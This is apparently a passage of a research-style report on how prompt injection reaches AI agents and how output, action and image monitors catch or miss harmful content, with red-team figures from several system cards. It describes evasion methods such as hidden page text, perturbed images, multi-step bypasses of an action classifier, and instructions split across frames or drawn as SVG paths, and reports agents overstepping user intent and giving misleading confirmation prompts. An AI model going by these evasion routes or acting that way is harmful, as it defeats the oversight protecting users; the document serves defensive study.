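A text screen can enforce a ban on web addresses outside an approved list without understanding the answer. Glukhov and colleagues call this kind of ban a syntactic rule. The rule fails if strangers can read data sent to an approved site. It also misses data that never appears in the answer. *Exposing Prompt Injection in AI Browser Agents*, by afadeev, describes demonstrations in which Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, took a private email address from a site where the user was logged in and passed it to an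 outside server. An agent can do this by typing the data into a web page, so a screen on its final message would miss it.

A planted instruction can also distort what the agent tells the user, for instance by making it recommend a particular product. *Multimodal prompt injection* (Schneider, 2026) summarizes a study by Clusmann and colleagues (2025) that used 594 attack samples to test models on medical images. Instructions that human observers could not see in the images led every model to give harmful diagnostic answers. If such an instruction made a model call a diseased organ healthy, the answer would read like an ordinary sentence from a medical report, and only someone who had examined the image could tell it was wrong.

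Omissions are even harder for a screen to catch. Schneider also describes a 0.64-second sound that Raina and colleagues (2024) built to make Whisper, OpenAI's transcription model, treat a recording as finished. When they put it at the start of a recording, Whisper produced no transcript more than 97 percent of the time. A screen cannot detect that a transcript, or a line about a contract deadline, is missing unless it has access to the source. A developer could have a second model read the source and compare it with the output, but the planted instruction might work on that model too.

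### In the pixels or in the page's text

An agent that uses a web browser may receive a page as a screenshot, as text taken from the page's code, or as both. Reports on prompt injection often don't distinguish between these formats, although the difference affects what a text filter would miss.

In a November 2025 post, Anthropic gives the example of an email with instructions in white text, which the user can't see but the agent processes. This works on an agent that reads the email's text, but an agent that receives only screenshots would probably miss the instructions, because white letters don't show on a white background. An instruction can reach the second kind of agent only if it is visible in the image, either as text the user overlooks or as changes too slight for people to notice.

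In a study that Schneider summarizes, Pathade (2025) tested eight models with instructions hidden by slight changes to an image. The attacks succeeded about 14 percent of the time on commercial models and up to 37 percent on open ones. Pathade estimated that recompressing and blurring images, together with detectors and monitoring, could reduce the attacks' effectiveness by about three quarters.

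Instructions printed in plain view also work. Schneider reports that Burbano and colleagues put printed signs in front of real robotic vehicles, and the models controlling the vehicles treated the words as instructions. The attacks often succeeded in tests of driving, drone landing and tracking from the air. These are some of the clearest cases of injection through images alone. Because the vehicle responds by moving, there may be no written answer to screen.

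Some of the attempts found on public websites use plain text. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Zscaler, a security company, found sites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments. The hidden text is evidence that someone tried this, but not that any agent paid.

### OpenAI's screen monitor

OpenAI's Operator controls a mouse and keyboard and works from screenshots, so the text on a malicious page reaches it as pixels. The *Operator System Card* (2025) describes a test with 31 scenarios that had fooled earlier versions of the model. Operator followed the planted instruction in 62 percent of them with no safeguards, in 47 percent when its prompt warned against such instructions, and in 23 percent after further training. OpenAI reviewed the remaining cases by hand and considered only one a real concern. These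 rates don't show how often an attack would succeed in practice, because the test left out scenarios that had never worked and attacks that nobody had yet invented.

OpenAI also added a monitor that looks for planted instructions on the screen and pauses the agent if it flags any. According to the card for a later version of Operator, built on the o3 model, the monitor takes the current screenshot as input. It therefore screens image input, and an attacker who controls the page controls part of that input. The argument for output screening doesn't apply to this monitor.

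The monitor caught 76 of 77 injection attempts from red-teaming sessions, and Operator didn't follow the one the monitor missed. The monitor also flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens (0.34 percent). A task can involve many screens, so the chance of a false alarm is higher per task than per screen. If false alarms were independent, a task with 50 screens would have about a 15 percent chance of at least one unnecessary pause.

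OpenAI reports that 90 percent of the monitor's flags were correct in its test of injection attempts. In normal use the share would be much lower, because injections are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that one screen in 10,000 contains an injection. Out of a million screens, the monitor would correctly flag 99 and wrongly flag about 3,360, so only about 3 percent of its flags would be correct. Users who see that many false warnings may stop taking the monitor seriously.

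The monitor's catch rate rose from 79 to 99 percent after OpenAI updated it in response to one red-teaming session. The update took only a day, which is encouraging, but the lower figure is probably a better guide to how well the monitor catches a new kind of attack. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Operator* describes how a security researcher later built demonstrations that got past the monitor on the live product and reported them to OpenAI.

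### A competition that required a harmless answer

Dziemian and colleagues designed their competition around the problem of the caterer's flyer. In most of its 41 scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final message gave no sign of it. A program checked the action, and a language model scored the message. (Seven scenarios checked only the action, and two only the message.)

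The competition's 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A screen on the final message would therefore have missed successful attacks on every model. Dziemian and colleagues consider the agents' action logs too long and complex for users to inspect effectively.

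The participants could read the whole conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause, advantages that real attackers usually lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard the results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. They also chose harmful actions related to the agent's current task, which makes an attack harder to notice than an obviously unrelated action would.

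Only 8 of the 41 scenarios involved agents that work from screenshots. The others used coding tools or text returned by other software, so the overall success rates mostly reflect injection through text.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a follow-up to the competition, with 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks that had worked on several models. A single attempt succeeded 0.2 percent of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1 percent against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Within 15 attempts, the rates rose to 2.0 and 20.0 percent. If each attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol had an independent 3.1 percent chance of success, at least one of 15 would succeed about 38 percent of the time. The observed rate of 20.0 percent is lower, which suggests that successes cluster in certain scenarios and that an attacker who fails several times in one scenario may do better to try another.

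These results again combine coding, screen use and tool use. Anthropic selected the attacks and compared its own model with competitors' models. However, it ran Claude without additional safeguards, and the other models may have had some.

### Anthropic's tests of three kinds of agents

The same system card separates agents that write code, agents that operate a computer through its screen, and agents that browse the web. For coding and computer use, an automated attacker called Shade made 200 attempts in each scenario. For browsing, the attacks came from professional red-teamers, with 10 attempts in each scenario.

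The safeguards in the coding and computer-use tests were probes, which inspect incoming material for planted instructions before the model acts on it. The browser test used "auto mode", which adds a classifier that can block the agent's tool calls. This table gives the share of attempts that succeeded against Opus 5 and its predecessor, both with extended reasoning:

| Type of agent | How the instruction arrived | Scenarios | Opus 5: without and with safeguards | Opus 4.8: without and with safeguards |
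|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Text | 40 | 0.56%, 0.18% | 7.03%, 2.09% |
| Computer use | Mainly on screen | 14 | 0.54%, 0.25% | 7.14%, 5.11% |
| Browser | Screenshots or page text | 129 | 3.70%, 0% | 31.5%, 0.08% |

Comparing coding with computer use comes closest to comparing text with images. Without safeguards, Opus 4.8 was about equally vulnerable in both, but the probes reduced successful attacks by 70 percent in coding and only 28 percent in computer use. For Claude Sonnet 5, also with extended reasoning, the reductions were 71 and 35 percent. We would expect this difference if probes detect planted instructions more easily in text than on a screen.

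The pattern doesn't hold for every model. For Claude Mythos 5, probes stopped 9 percent of the successful attacks in coding and 44 percent in computer use. Shade also practiced on earlier models before the coding test, but directly on the test cases for computer use. A fair comparison would give the same agent the same instruction as text and as an image, but Anthropic did not report one.

An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, showed a larger difference between the settings. VentureBeat reports that attacks on it never succeeded in a constrained coding environment. When the model worked through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6 percent of cases without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. These last two figures match 11 and 8 out of 14 scenarios, so the test was probably small,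 like the later test of Opus 5.

Anthropic's browser results combine attacks "via screenshots or page reads", so we can't tell which form, if either, did better without safeguards. With auto mode on, no attack of either form succeeded against Opus 5. Ten attempts in one scenario are not independent tests, so it is safer to count scenarios. Even with no successes in 129 scenarios, an attacker might still be able to succeed in about 2 percent of similar ones.

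Auto mode combines the probes with the action classifier, and Anthropic gives no separate browser results for each, so it is unclear how many attacks the classifier stopped. Because the probes check incoming data and the classifier checks actions, Anthropic says that an attack has to defeat them "independently". But as with the safeguards in the leak formula, an attack that gets past one may be more likely to get past the other. For example, both might miss a subtle instruction that asks for an ordinary-looking action.

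Browser safeguards have improved considerably. In August 2025, Anthropic's first safeguards for its browser agent cut the attack success rate from 23.6 to 11.2 percent, which Willison (2025) called "a catastrophic failure rate". According to the November 2025 post, newer safeguards cut the rate from 8.0 to 1.4 percent for Claude Opus 4.5, while the older ones cut it only to 7.6 percent in the same test. However, the tests have changed. Opus 4.8 is newer than Opus 4.5, yet attacks on it succeeded 31.5 percent of the time without safeguards in the 2026 test. The most likely reason is that the attacks got better, so these results should not be read as a single trend.

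Anthropic had already reported a zero in August 2025, when it said that new safeguards had reduced the success rate of four browser-specific types of attack from 35.7 percent to zero. Its examples were text, such as invisible form fields and browser tab titles. Three months later, attacks from a broader set were still succeeding. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* is more hopeful about the latest zero, but notes that it holds only with auto mode on and that OpenAI has said the problem may never be fully solved.

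### A tool call is also text

The command to the mail program is text, so a developer can screen tool calls as well as answers. But a screen for harmful content will still pass the command for the guest list.

A screen that checks whether the manager authorized the command could block it, because the manager asked only for a summary. That screen needs the manager's request as well as the command, so it resembles an exchange classifier, except that it checks for authorization.

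Anthropic says auto mode in Claude Code, its coding agent, is meant to catch dangerous actions that don't match the user's intent and let the rest go ahead without asking. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a classifier checks each tool call and aims to block those that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. A list of forbidden subjects would not capture these criteria, because they depend on what an action does and whether it is authorized.

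BestHub's *What Problem Does Claude Code's Auto Mode Actually Solve?* summarizes Anthropic's tests of the classifier. A fast filter flags suspicious actions, and a slower check that reasons about them makes the final decision. The system wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of harmless cases in 10,000 real requests from inside Anthropic. It missed 5.7 percent of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

It also missed 17 percent of 52 "overeager" actions, in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted without any attacker involved. These cases test the same judgment about authorization. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. A higher miss rate than for data leaks would make sense, since it is often unclear what a user has permitted, such as whether a request to tidy a folder includes deleting old drafts.

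If 0.4 percent of all actions were wrongly blocked, a session of 100 actions would have about a 33 percent chance of at least one wrong block, which could be disruptive. Anthropic says that after a block, Claude usually finds a safer way to continue or asks the user. But an agent following a planted instruction might find another way to send the guest list. Auto mode limits such attempts by going back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

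### What the monitor should read

An action monitor could read only the user's typed request and the proposed command. It would then not receive the planted instruction, whether that was in the flyer's pixels or in text. The main argument for output-only screens thus applies to authorization as well as harmful content. A monitor that also read the flyer could be misled by the instruction, or by a line claiming that the manager had already approved the email.

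If the manager writes "Send the guest list to the address on the flyer", the manager has authorized sending the list, but the address itself is only in the picture. A monitor that doesn't see the flyer can't determine whether the agent picked the caterer's address or one that an attacker had added.

The problem is worse for agents that work through a screen. Their tool calls often give only the coordinates of a click, which don't show whether the button there reads "Cancel" or "Pay now". To find out, the monitor has to read the screenshot or get the button's label from the page's code, and an attacker who wrote the page controls both. Commands to send email or delete files are easier to check because they name the recipient or the file.

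A monitor that judges one action at a time can also miss harm that builds up over several actions. In *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, Crosley reports that a researcher named Rehberger got past auto mode with Opus 5 in three or four of every five runs by using steps that each looked reasonable, although an outside evaluation for Anthropic had found an attack success rate of 0.00 percent over 72 scenarios. Rehberger's method resembles the mosaic prompts from the mathematical results, but combines permitted actions instead of permitted answers.

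The exact enforcement in Amer and colleagues' theorem is impossible here because nobody can specify in advance everything a user would not want, so the monitor has to make uncertain judgments.

### Taking abilities away

A developer can avoid some of these judgments by giving the agent fewer abilities. If an agent that summarizes flyers has no access to email, it can't email anyone the guest list. Willison describes a setting in Anthropic's browser agent that lets users grant or withdraw access to individual websites. OpenAI blocked Operator from some sites and trained it to refuse tasks such as banking transactions. It refused such tasks 94 percent of the time on a synthetic test. Limits like these don't require anyone to recognize an attack, but they also make the agent much less useful.

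Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which Schneider also describes, restricts the agent separately for each task. One language model reads only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. Another model reads untrusted material such as the flyer, but it can't take actions. For the manager's request, the plan would be to read the flyer, summarize it and display the summary. The flyer can affect the wording of the summary, but it can't add a step that sends an email.

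CaMeL also labels each piece of data with its origin. If the manager asks the agent to email the address on the flyer, the plan includes sending an email, but the address is labeled as coming from an untrusted image, so the system can require further approval before using it. CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks in AgentDojo, a test set for agents, compared with 84 percent for an agent without it.

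This protection works well for tool calls, and it should work for data leaks through links if the system also checks the addresses in the answer. It doesn't prevent a distorted summary, because the summary still depends on the model that reads the flyer. It is also harder to apply to an agent that works through a screen, because the agent's next click often depends on what a page shows, so a plan written in advance can't specify every step.

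### Asking the user

Users know better than any monitor what they want. OpenAI trained Operator to ask the user for confirmation before it completes a purchase, sends an email or takes other actions that are hard to undo. On 607 tasks that called for a confirmation, it asked 92 percent of the time. OpenAI estimates that confirmations cut the risk from the model's own mistakes by about 90 percent. In a trial without safeguards, Operator made 13 errors in 100 tasks, including sending an email to the wrong person.

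On sensitive sites such as email, Operator also has a "watch mode" that pauses the agent when the user stops watching. These measures should also help against planted instructions, although an attack might make the agent skip asking the user for confirmation. It would be safer to have ordinary software, which the model doesn't control, ask for that confirmation.

The question must also be accurate. In one example that OpenAI presents as a successful defense, Operator checks a user's email, finds a message with a link to a survey, and asks whether to continue. But it tells the user that the email is "from you" and that the user had requested the survey, claims it presumably took from the malicious message. The user can still refuse, but has to decide using misleading information. For the guest list, showing the actual recipient and attachment would be better than showing the agent's explanation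 of them.

People also approve requests without reading them. Hyrax's *Claude Code Goes Auto-Default Aug 14* (2026) reports on a study in which Anthropic planted dangerous commands in the work of 1,053 paid testers. The testers caught 13.6 percent of the commands, while auto mode's classifier caught 89 percent. Coding agents ask for permission very often, which encourages people to click through. Users might read the requests more carefully if an agent asked only before sending email or spending money.

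## Developers' reports on models that answer in speech and pictures

A text screen can't directly check a chatbot's answer if the answer is speech or an image, even if the chatbot takes no actions. The developer can use other software to convert the speech or image into text for the existing screen, or build a classifier that examines the speech or image directly. OpenAI does both, and nearly all the published measurements seem to come from its system cards, the safety reports it releases with new models.

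### What a transcript keeps and loses

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes a model that handles text, images and sound in a single neural network, so it can answer in speech without producing text at any point. To screen spoken conversations, OpenAI transcribes both sides and runs its existing text classifier on the transcripts. The system blocks the answer if the classifier finds content in certain high-severity categories.

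If a user asks aloud how to fold a paper airplane and the model answers aloud, a transcript keeps the words and reads much like a typed answer, so the screen can apply the same rules to it. If the transcriber gets a technical term wrong, the screen could miss that term, but most instructions contain plenty of other evidence.

OpenAI also tested whether GPT-4o's safety training carried over to speech. It had synthetic voices read out the requests from its text tests, then graded transcripts of the spoken answers. The model avoided unsafe answers 95 percent of the time in text and 93 percent in speech. These figures measure the model's refusals, not the screening of its output, and because OpenAI graded only transcripts, the test could not detect harm in the sound itself. Synthetic voices also lack the background noise and cross-talk of real calls, and OpenAI mentions anecdotal evidence that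 noise, echoes and interruptions made the model less safe.

A transcript doesn't record whose voice was used. "I need you to send the money today" reads the same whether it is spoken in a stock voice or in an imitation of the listener's sister. In testing, GPT-4o occasionally imitated the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI responded by allowing only preset voices, made with actors, and by building a classifier that checks the voice as the audio streams and blocks the output if the voice doesn't match.

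In OpenAI's internal tests, this classifier caught every meaningful deviation from the preset voice. Its flags were correct 96 percent of the time in English and 95 percent of the time in other languages. As with Operator's monitor, these rates would probably be lower in ordinary use. OpenAI acknowledges that the system cuts off more non-English conversations than necessary.

A model's voice can also change unexpectedly without any attack. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio Model Card* warns that the voice in its live translation may shift after a long pause or change gender. The transcript could still be a perfect translation, so checking the text might not reveal the change.

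Music also needs its own check, since a transcript contains a song's lyrics but not its tune. OpenAI built filters to block music in GPT-4o's output. For its video generator, Sora, OpenAI scans transcripts of generated speech and separately blocks attempts to imitate living artists' music, according to *Creating with Sora safely*.

Tone is harder to screen, because there is no list of forbidden tones. "I know where you live" may be a threat or a friendly offer of a lift, depending on how it is said. Some red-teamers feared that false claims would persuade people more when the model spoke them with emotion. In OpenAI's experiment on political opinions, with more than 3,800 participants, GPT-4o's audio clips shifted opinions 78 percent as much as clips of human speakers. That is mildly reassuring, but the experiment did not test whether the same words persuade people more when the model speaks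 them than when they appear as text.

OpenAI added a stricter input check for erotic and violent language, which may affect people more when they hear it than when they read it. The check blocks the answer if the transcript of the user's speech contains such language, so it would miss a request made in a picture.

### Speech that the user has already heard

GPT-4o takes about a third of a second, on average, to start answering. At 150 words a minute, a 12-word sentence takes about five seconds to say, so a screen that waited for the end of each sentence would delay every reply by about that long, unless the model generated speech faster than the service played it. If the service plays the sound immediately and the screen's result arrives two seconds later, the user hears about five words of a harmful answer before the service can stop it. Written answers pose the same problem, but readers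 tolerate a short delay better than people in conversation do.

OpenAI's newer voice models can listen and speak at the same time. The company's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes checks on inputs and outputs "as the conversation unfolds". When a check detects something potentially unsafe, the system can steer or interrupt the answer, play a spoken safety message, show support resources as text, or end the call, but it cannot take back what the user has already heard.

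OpenAI does not publish a miss rate for these checks, but it does score the models' answers. On requests from real users about illicit behavior, the score rose from 0.74 for the previous voice model to 0.97 for GPT-Live-1. But OpenAI built this test around cases that the previous models handled badly, so almost any new model would probably have looked like an improvement. The red-teamers tested GPT-Live without the system-level checks, so their results don't measure the checks either.

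The design of a voice assistant affects where a screen can work. In an older design, one program turns the user's speech into text, a language model writes an answer, and another program reads it aloud, so a screen can check the exact words before any sound is produced. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* presents the newer model as an improvement because it handles both incoming and outgoing sound itself, with less delay. However, this leaves no finished text to screen before the answer is spoken.

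But GPT-Live-1 can also delegate harder questions to a text model, such as GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI says the text model's safeguards apply to the delegated work. Detailed technical answers, which a text screen most needs to catch, seem likely to come from the text model. If so, a screen could often check the dangerous part of a spoken answer while it is still text.

### Words drawn in a picture

If a user asks for the folding instructions as an image of a printed page, software can extract the words from the generated image and pass them to a text screen, just as it can with a photographed question. OpenAI warned in 2025 that GPT-4o's image generator could, without safeguards, provide "schematics and instructions for making weapons".

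A developer who sends the picture directly to a moderation service may not get the same protection. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a free classifier that accepts both text and images. It checks images for violence, self-harm and most sexual content, but checks only text for harassment, hate and advice on committing crimes. To screen an image of burglary instructions, a developer would therefore need to extract the text first.

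The classifier's published scores are also for text alone. Each score combines precision and recall across all thresholds, and 1 is perfect. The classifier scored 0.95 on sexual content but 0.75 on advice about crimes, so extracting the words does not guarantee a reliable classification.

A diagram is harder to convert to text. Drawings of six folds with arrows and numbers can teach someone to make a paper airplane, but text extraction would return only "1 2 3 4 5 6". A model could describe the drawings in words for a text screen to check, but a description like "a person folding a sheet of paper" leaves out the folding instructions the user wanted.

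Some models can also divide an answer between text and pictures. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* card (2026) describes a model that produces both in its response. If a set of instructions had its odd-numbered steps in the text and its even-numbered steps in a picture, separate screens would each judge only half of the steps. Extracting the words from the picture and putting them back in order with the text would solve this, as long as the picture gives its steps in words.

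According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), OpenAI asked the model for pictures, such as infographics, that might help a novice make biotoxins or other dangerous substances. A bioweapons expert judged that a few of the pictures were accurate enough that they might help. OpenAI then wrote a version of its biological safety policy for images and applied it with a multimodal monitor, a model that takes the picture itself as input and reasons about whether it breaks the policy.

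OpenAI assembled 772 images of this kind to test the monitor. It reports that precision and recall were "comparable" to those of its screens for text about biological risks, but gives no figures for either. The figures would be useful because few other tests come so close to comparing the same kind of harm in text and pictures.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a different test, which measured the next model's knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI gave the model questions from tests for language models and told it to draw an image containing its working and a final answer. OpenAI then graded the answer in the image. The model's abilities stayed below OpenAI's "High" risk threshold in both subjects. The method also shows that an image generator can produce written technical answers that a grader can read, as a text screen requires.

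### Screens for harmful imagery

Violent or sexual pictures may contain no words, so OpenAI's generators rely on filters that examine images. After separate checks on the prompt, a classifier for child sexual abuse material and a multimodal monitor checked each image the 2025 generator produced. In tests based on attempts by outside red-teamers, the system produced unsafe output in 4.5 percent of cases and refused 5.9 percent of acceptable requests. Letting the chat model refuse requests as well reduced unsafe output to 2.9 percent but raised wrongful refusals to 14.4 percent.

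Those figures combine the prompt and image checks. The Images 2.0 card separates them, which makes it unusually informative. OpenAI generated images from prompts designed to break its rules, and a grading model picked out the violations by a consensus of ten judgments. OpenAI then counted how many of those images each check would have stopped:

| Mode | Violating images | Stopped by the image check | Stopped by the prompt check | Missed by both |
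|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 685 | 598 (87.3%) | 529 (77.2%) | 27 (3.9%) |
| Thinking | 464 | 357 (76.9%) | 222 (47.8%) | 58 (12.5%) |

In thinking mode, the model reasons before it draws and often turns a harmful request into a safe picture. It produced violating images in only 6.7 percent of attempts, compared with 22 percent in standard mode. The two checks missed a larger share of the violating images in thinking mode, possibly because the remaining violations are subtler and harder to catch. As a share of all attempts, the unsafe images that got past both checks were almost the same, at 0.8 percent in thinking mode and 0.9 percent in standard mode.

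These counts also give the last term of the leak formula from the first section. In standard mode, the image check missed 27 of the 156 violations that the prompt check had missed, or 17 percent, compared with 11 percent of those the prompt check had caught. In thinking mode, the rates were 24 and 22 percent. The two checks shared some weaknesses in standard mode and hardly any in thinking mode, so the image check worked nearly as well on violations the prompt check had missed as on those it had caught.

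The results for Images 2.5 give more detail on the kind of harm. Overall, 1.09 percent of hard prompts led to an unsafe image from Sunburst, the more detailed version, and 1.41 percent from Flare, the faster version. Results varied much more by category of harm than by version. With Sunburst, the safeguards blocked 89.1 percent of outcomes for sexual content and let 0.52 percent through as unsafe images. For wrongdoing, they blocked 10.2 percent and let 2.86 percent through.

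The percentages are consistent with a test of 193 sexual prompts and 245 prompts about wrongdoing. If those were the numbers, the safeguards missed 1 of 173 unsafe sexual outcomes but 7 of 32 unsafe outcomes about wrongdoing. The real miss rates could be higher, because some of the blocked prompts might have led to harmless images. Nudity is visible in a picture, but whether a picture helps with a crime may depend on its words or on what someone plans to do with it. OpenAI does not say how many of the wrongdoing images contained text, so it is unclear whether extracting the words would have caught more of them.

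OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes safeguards that check a video's frames, a written description of the scene, and a transcript of the speech. To test them, OpenAI ran red-teamers' prompts through a version of Sora trained to comply, so that refusals would not reduce the number of unsafe videos. The safeguards missed between 0.3 percent (self-harm) and 4.9 percent (violence and gore) of unsafe videos, and wrongly blocked between 0.9 and 5.4 percent of acceptable ones. OpenAI does not report how many violations each type of check caught, so how much the transcripts helped is unknown.

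Some videos are harmful only because of facts outside them. A video of a real person, for example, looks the same whether or not that person agreed to appear in it. For the Sora 2 launch, OpenAI blocked videos of real people unless those people had consented through a dedicated feature in the app. Such videos require a check on permission as well as content, as does an agent's command to email a guest list.

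OpenAI also relies on provenance, meaning hidden marks that help people check where a picture or recording came from. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) says the company added an inaudible watermark to generated speech in July 2026. A watermark can help expose a fake recording, but it does not prevent people from hearing it.

### Outside tests

In June 2026, Malwarebytes, a security company, reported on a test by Mindgard, which looks for weaknesses in AI systems. The tester said that ChatGPT's image filters "completely fell away" and that the chatbot showed him a violent picture of a dead woman. CybersecAsia's *Generative AI chatbot found to autonomously generate violent images from benign prompts*, which seems to describe the same work, adds that the prompts were slightly altered versions of a harmless one and did not explicitly ask for violence or sex.

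Such a request contains little that a prompt check could flag, so blocking it depends mostly on the image check, which also failed in this test. Neither account gives a success rate, so the results can't be compared with OpenAI's figures of 1 or 2 percent, which come from fixed sets of prompts. Independent tests of screens for spoken answers are even harder to find.

### Animations and drawing code

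ChatGPT's image generator gained animation in November 2026, with Images 2.6. Mediasat's *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026) explains that the model draws a sheet of successive frames, which then play in a loop. Frames that are harmless individually may form a harmful animation. According to Arab48's *"تشات جي بي تي" يحصل على أدوات جديدة لإنشاء الصور المتحركة وتحريرها* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges in its card for the model that harm can come from the motion or the order of the frames, and that detecting it remains difficult. OpenAI therefore made some of its rules stricter for animations than for still pictures.

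Words can be spread across frames in the same way. An animation could show the folding instructions one word at a time, so no frame would contain a complete step. A screen would have to extract the words from every frame and join them in order, which is easy for a short loop and much easier than judging a movement.

Images 2.6 can also export pictures as SVG, a format that stores a drawing as text. An SVG file lists shapes and their positions, and a browser turns the list into a picture. The file may contain readable words, such as

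`<text x="10" y="20">Fold the sheet in half</text>`

but it can also draw each letter as a shape. This line draws a capital L:

`<path d="M10 10 V50 H30" fill="none" stroke="black"/>`

An image file written as text can draw the letter L as a line down and then a line to the right. A whole page of instructions could be drawn this way. A text screen would receive every character of the file but find no words in it, although the user would see an ordinary printed page.

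When a model generates a picture first and then exports it as an SVG file, the developer can check the finished picture. Screening is harder when a chat model writes drawing code as part of a text answer. The developer should then render the code and check the picture before releasing the answer, because the user may copy the code and open it where the developer can't see the result. The developer should also check the code itself, which can contain comments or hidden text that never appear in the picture.

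Rendering the code once may not be enough if it contains a program, which might draw a flower at first and harmful instructions after ten seconds or a click. No algorithm can work out for every program what it will eventually draw, by the same reasoning as in Rice's theorem. A service can avoid the problem in drawings it displays itself by not running the programs inside them, but it can't stop users from running the code elsewhere.

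### How much weight the figures can bear

OpenAI chose the test prompts, wrote the rules, and used an automated grader in the image tests. As with Llama Guard 3 in the audio experiments, the screen will look better than it is if the grader misses the same harm. OpenAI acknowledges that the grader's labels may contain errors and that results on the hard prompts do not measure how often unsafe images reach ordinary users.

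The figures are useful mainly for comparisons within a single test, because they also shift from one report to the next. In April 2026, 0.9 percent of the Images 2.0 attempts in standard mode ended in an unsafe image that both checks missed. In September, OpenAI gave 1.64 percent for Images 2.0 as the baseline for its successor. The prompts, the grader or the safeguards may have changed. For Images 2.6, Arab48 reports 1.72 percent for Sunburst and 2.14 percent for Flare, both higher than the September figures for Images 2.5. Yet when OpenAI compared the two generations directly, it found no statistically significant overall difference.

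Safeguards can also change after a report is published. OpenAI wrote in the Sora 2 card that specific protections might change, and it compares GPT-Live with the latest versions of older models, whose scores may differ from those at launch. Products built on the same model may also apply different rules. In *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user complains that the programming interface rejected images that ChatGPT allowed, and quotes an error message that attributes the block to the output stage. One complaint is weak evidence, but results from testing ChatGPT may not apply to every service built on the same model.

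Outside researchers often cannot fill these gaps. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI model cards are an urgent necessity for child safety* notes that fewer than five companies sell classifiers for new child abuse imagery, and that these companies have little incentive to publish how well their classifiers work. Independent checks are especially difficult because possessing the test material is illegal. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page now lists a model card for a classifier of its own.

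For requests made through images and audio, the most important omission from developers' reports is separate results for each form of request. OpenAI tested its 2025 image generator on thousands of synthetic conversations, some with uploaded images and some without, but published only combined results. Separate results would show whether the safeguards worked as well when part of the request was in a picture, and OpenAI presumably has the data to produce them.

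### What conversion can bring within reach

A text screen can judge an answer in speech or pictures when its harm is in the words and software can recover them in time. The following table applies that test to the main kinds of output:

| Output | What a text screen can read | What still needs another check |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken instructions | A transcript | Words that the user hears before the verdict |
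| Imitated voice, threatening tone or music | Only the words, if there are any | The voice, tone or tune |
| Page of instructions drawn as an image | The extracted words | Any pictures that add to them |
| Diagram with few words | Labels and perhaps a description | Arrows, shapes and positions |
| Violent or sexual picture | A description | The picture itself |
| Animation | Words from all the frames, in order | The movement |
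| Drawing code | The code, and any words in the rendered picture | Everything else in the picture |

A text screen can catch a harmful picture from its description only if the software that writes the description detects the harm and mentions it. If the software describes a violent scene as "two people in a kitchen", the text screen will pass it. To describe the scene correctly, the software has to recognize the violence, which is most of what an image classifier would have to do.
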